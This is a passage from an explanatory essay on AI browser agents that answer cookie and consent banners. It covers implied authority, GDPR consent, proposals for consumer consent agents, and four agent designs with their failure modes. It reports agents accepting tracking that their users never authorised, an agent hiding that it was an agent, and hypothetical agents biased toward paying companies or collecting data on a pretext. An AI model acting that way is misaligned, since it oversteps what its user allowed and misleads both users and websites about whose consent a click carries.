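Legally, a human agent can bind the person she acts for if that person authorised the act, expressly or by implication, or led the other side to believe so. Implied authority covers what a task reasonably requires. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the comparison is only an analogy, though a useful one. Finding a shoe price doesn't require accepting advertising cookies when "deny all" is next to "accept all", so a human assistant in the shoe test would have had no implied authority to accept them. A site that offers no way to refuse is a harder case, though the user might prefer another shop.

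American statutes on electronic contracts are more generous to the website. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, explain that two software agents can form a contract even if nobody reviews its terms. Federal law recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person. These rules may keep an agreement in force despite the agent's mistake, which would leave the user to seek compensation from the agent's developer. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides, notes an exception for a person who makes a contract in error through the agent and had no chance to prevent the error, who must be able to avoid the contract. The slides also list consent to tracking among the acts that perhaps only a human should perform.

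Even if an agent's click binds a user to a website's terms, she may not have consented to the use of her data. The GDPR defines consent as a free, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. In *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI*, Vrecar, a researcher at TU Wien in Austria, concludes from this definition that AI cannot consent for anyone. Vrecar would let AI explain privacy policies to people, though it may explain them wrongly. Limiting it to verified answers would reduce that risk, but those answers might not cover every real case.

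Vrecar would rather give people a consent interface in the browser, with the same layout on every site. Eight of the ten people who tested a prototype preferred it to ordinary banners. All ten were men aged 18 to 30, and half had a background in computer science, so Vrecar treats the result cautiously and plans a follow-up study.

The argument from the definition is convincing when the agent makes the decision, but weaker when the agent only communicates the user's decision. Suppose the hotel user tells her agent to accept cookies that count visitors on two news sites she knows and to refuse everything else. She has made the decision, and the agent passes it on. As with a browser signal, the agent can deliver her refusals everywhere, but it can deliver her acceptances only to companies she knew about when she gave the instruction.

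On the mental-state view of consent, a user who only asked for a shoe price has made no decision about cookies. On the communicative view, she has communicated with her agent but not with the website, which receives a click that looks like hers. Bolinger would let the website rely on that click only if nothing undermines it as a signal of consent. That condition becomes harder to meet as agents answer more banners. If agents answered a fifth of banners and accepted 84.5% of those, while people answered the rest and accepted 65%, about a quarter of all acceptances would come from agents.

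A website that knows its visitor is an agent has reason to doubt that a click shows the user's consent, but it may not know. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If agents labelled their clicks and recorded the instruction behind each one, websites could distinguish a user's decision from an agent's guess. Websites that profit from doubtful acceptances might not want these labels, but the GDPR requires them to be able to prove that the person consented.

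### Agents that might serve someone else

Kar and Yu want courts to stop enforcing most of the boilerplate in privacy policies. Pasquale and Carter, replying to them in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, consider how companies and consumers would respond. Companies would put their consent requests in short, plain language, but most people still wouldn't read them and would leave the reading to what Pasquale and Carter call automated consumer agents.

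An agent that answers consent requests would briefly interview its user about privacy and use the answers to decide how to respond to each request. Pasquale and Carter compare the interview to Five Wishes, a form for recording end-of-life care preferences. They expect the agent mainly to reject objectionable terms, not to negotiate. An earlier system, CLAUDETTE, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses in consumer contracts. If a contract had five such clauses and the system's errors were independent, it would find all five only about a third of the time.

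They worry most about who supplies the agents. Companies that depend on personal data could build lenient agents and promote them through app stores, where stricter rivals would be hard to find. Pasquale and Carter call this the "NetChoice" approach, after a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. A biased agent might play down the risks of a clause, or collect data itself on the pretext of needing it to explain the terms.

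Pasquale and Carter suggest licensing these agents, imposing fiduciary duties on them, or having governments provide them. The European Law Institute has proposed that an agent's provider disclose conflicts of interest, but Pasquale and Carter expect few people to read the disclosures. They also think the law may have to stop companies from cutting off existing customers whose agents refuse new terms.

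The shoe test shows little sign of such bias so far. Google earns most of its money from advertising, yet its agent asked the user. The only agent that accepted every banner came from Browser Use, a start-up, and its bundled extension suggests that the developers wanted to get rid of banners. But users could easily miss a bias because each sees only her own agent's choices. A tester could show an agent identical requests from two companies, one of which pays the agent's developer. If the agent accepted 40% of the paying company's requests and 10% of the other's, users would have good reason to distrust it.

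Even a loyal agent might sell its user's data too cheaply. Someone may reasonably let a banking app track her other apps for a small discount, but when enough customers agree, the bank gains information about their lives worth far more than it paid. Pasquale and Carter propose that companies pay people at least 66% of the data's expected value, or the same share as royalties. They expect companies to respond by hiring experts to value the data as low as possible. Higher payments also wouldn't protect other people the data describes, such as the hotel user's brother.

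Pasquale and Carter see these agents as a second-best solution because they think strong federal regulation is unlikely in the United States. They disagree with Vrecar less than the titles suggest, because Vrecar objects to software that gives consent, while they mostly want software that withholds it. They do disagree about acceptances that an agent infers from a short interview, and Vrecar's argument on this point is stronger, at least under the GDPR.

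### Four designs and their failures

A developer has to decide what the agent does when a banner appears and the user is away.

| Design | How it fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule set by the user | The request doesn't fit her categories, or she has changed her mind | She keeps correcting the agent's answers |
| Refusal by default | The site won't work without agreement | The agent leaves tasks unfinished, or its log contains acceptances |
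| Asking when stakes are high | The agent misjudges the stakes, or the user approves by reflex | The log contains access that she never approved, or approvals too fast for her to have read the request |
| Learned choice | The agent repeats errors in past clicks or follows the banner's design | Its answer changes with the colour of the buttons |

Consenter, a free browser extension, lets people set their privacy preferences once and applies them on websites they visit. By its own description, it is the first officially approved consent management service in Europe. Germany's federal data protection commissioner recognised it under section 26 of the TDDDG, a German law on privacy in digital services. This suggests regulators can accept automated answers if the person has set the rule. Users can change their choices in a dashboard, which also shows consents stored in the browser before they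 installed the extension. The extension runs on the user's device, and its developer says it doesn't need to collect data. But it requires access to users' browsing history and their data on every website, so they have to trust it a great deal.

A rule can also be too general to support consent. Rijo reports that the groups that want the EU to restore browser signals would make them binding for each company and purpose. This would help make consent more specific.

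Websites may also ignore the answer. According to figures from the privacy company Privado, cited in Woollaston's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (2026), 56% of European sites kept tracking people who had rejected cookies, and 87% of US sites ignored opt-out signals. An agent could log a refusal at every site while the tracking continued, so a developer should also check which cookies a site sets after the agent refuses.

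**Refusal by default.** If the user has said nothing, refusing is the safest answer because it avoids granting a permission the user might not have wanted. For cookies, estimates by Farronato and colleagues suggest that refusing leaves the average user slightly worse off but benefits those who strongly dislike sharing by a much larger amount. The developer should build the refusal into the software, because the model may not follow an instruction to refuse. If a site offers no way to refuse, the agent should look for the information elsewhere or tell the user what is blocking it.

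**Asking when stakes are high.** OpenAI advises developers to have an agent ask the user immediately before it changes account permissions or grants persistent access. The agent can accept a browser permission prompt without asking again if the user's original instruction explicitly allows it. When the agent asks about sensitive data, it should state what it will share, with whom and why. It should interrupt the user for a request to access an email account, but not for most cookie banners.

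A user can undo this design with one answer. Anthropic's help page for Claude's browser agent lists three options: allow one action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. It warns that under the second option, Claude may take unintended actions across the site. A user tired of questions may choose it anyway and, like Robb, find out afterwards how much it allows.

**Learned choice.** An agent that learns from a user's past clicks inherits their flaws, and it can also learn from its own clicks if they enter the same history. In trials by Saito and colleagues, uninstructed agents accepted about 85% of requests. A system trained on those clicks would infer that its user accepts requests at that rate, even if she had never answered one. Developers therefore need to keep the agent's clicks separate from the user's. They can test the agent by showing it the same request in several designs.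 If its answer depends on which button is highlighted, it is following the website's design rather than the user's preferences.

A developer can combine these designs. While the hotel user is away, her agent could refuse cookies by default, accept the few kinds she has chosen for sites she knows, and use what it has learned only to suggest changes to her rules. If a hotel asks for access to her email account, the agent should leave the request unanswered until she returns.
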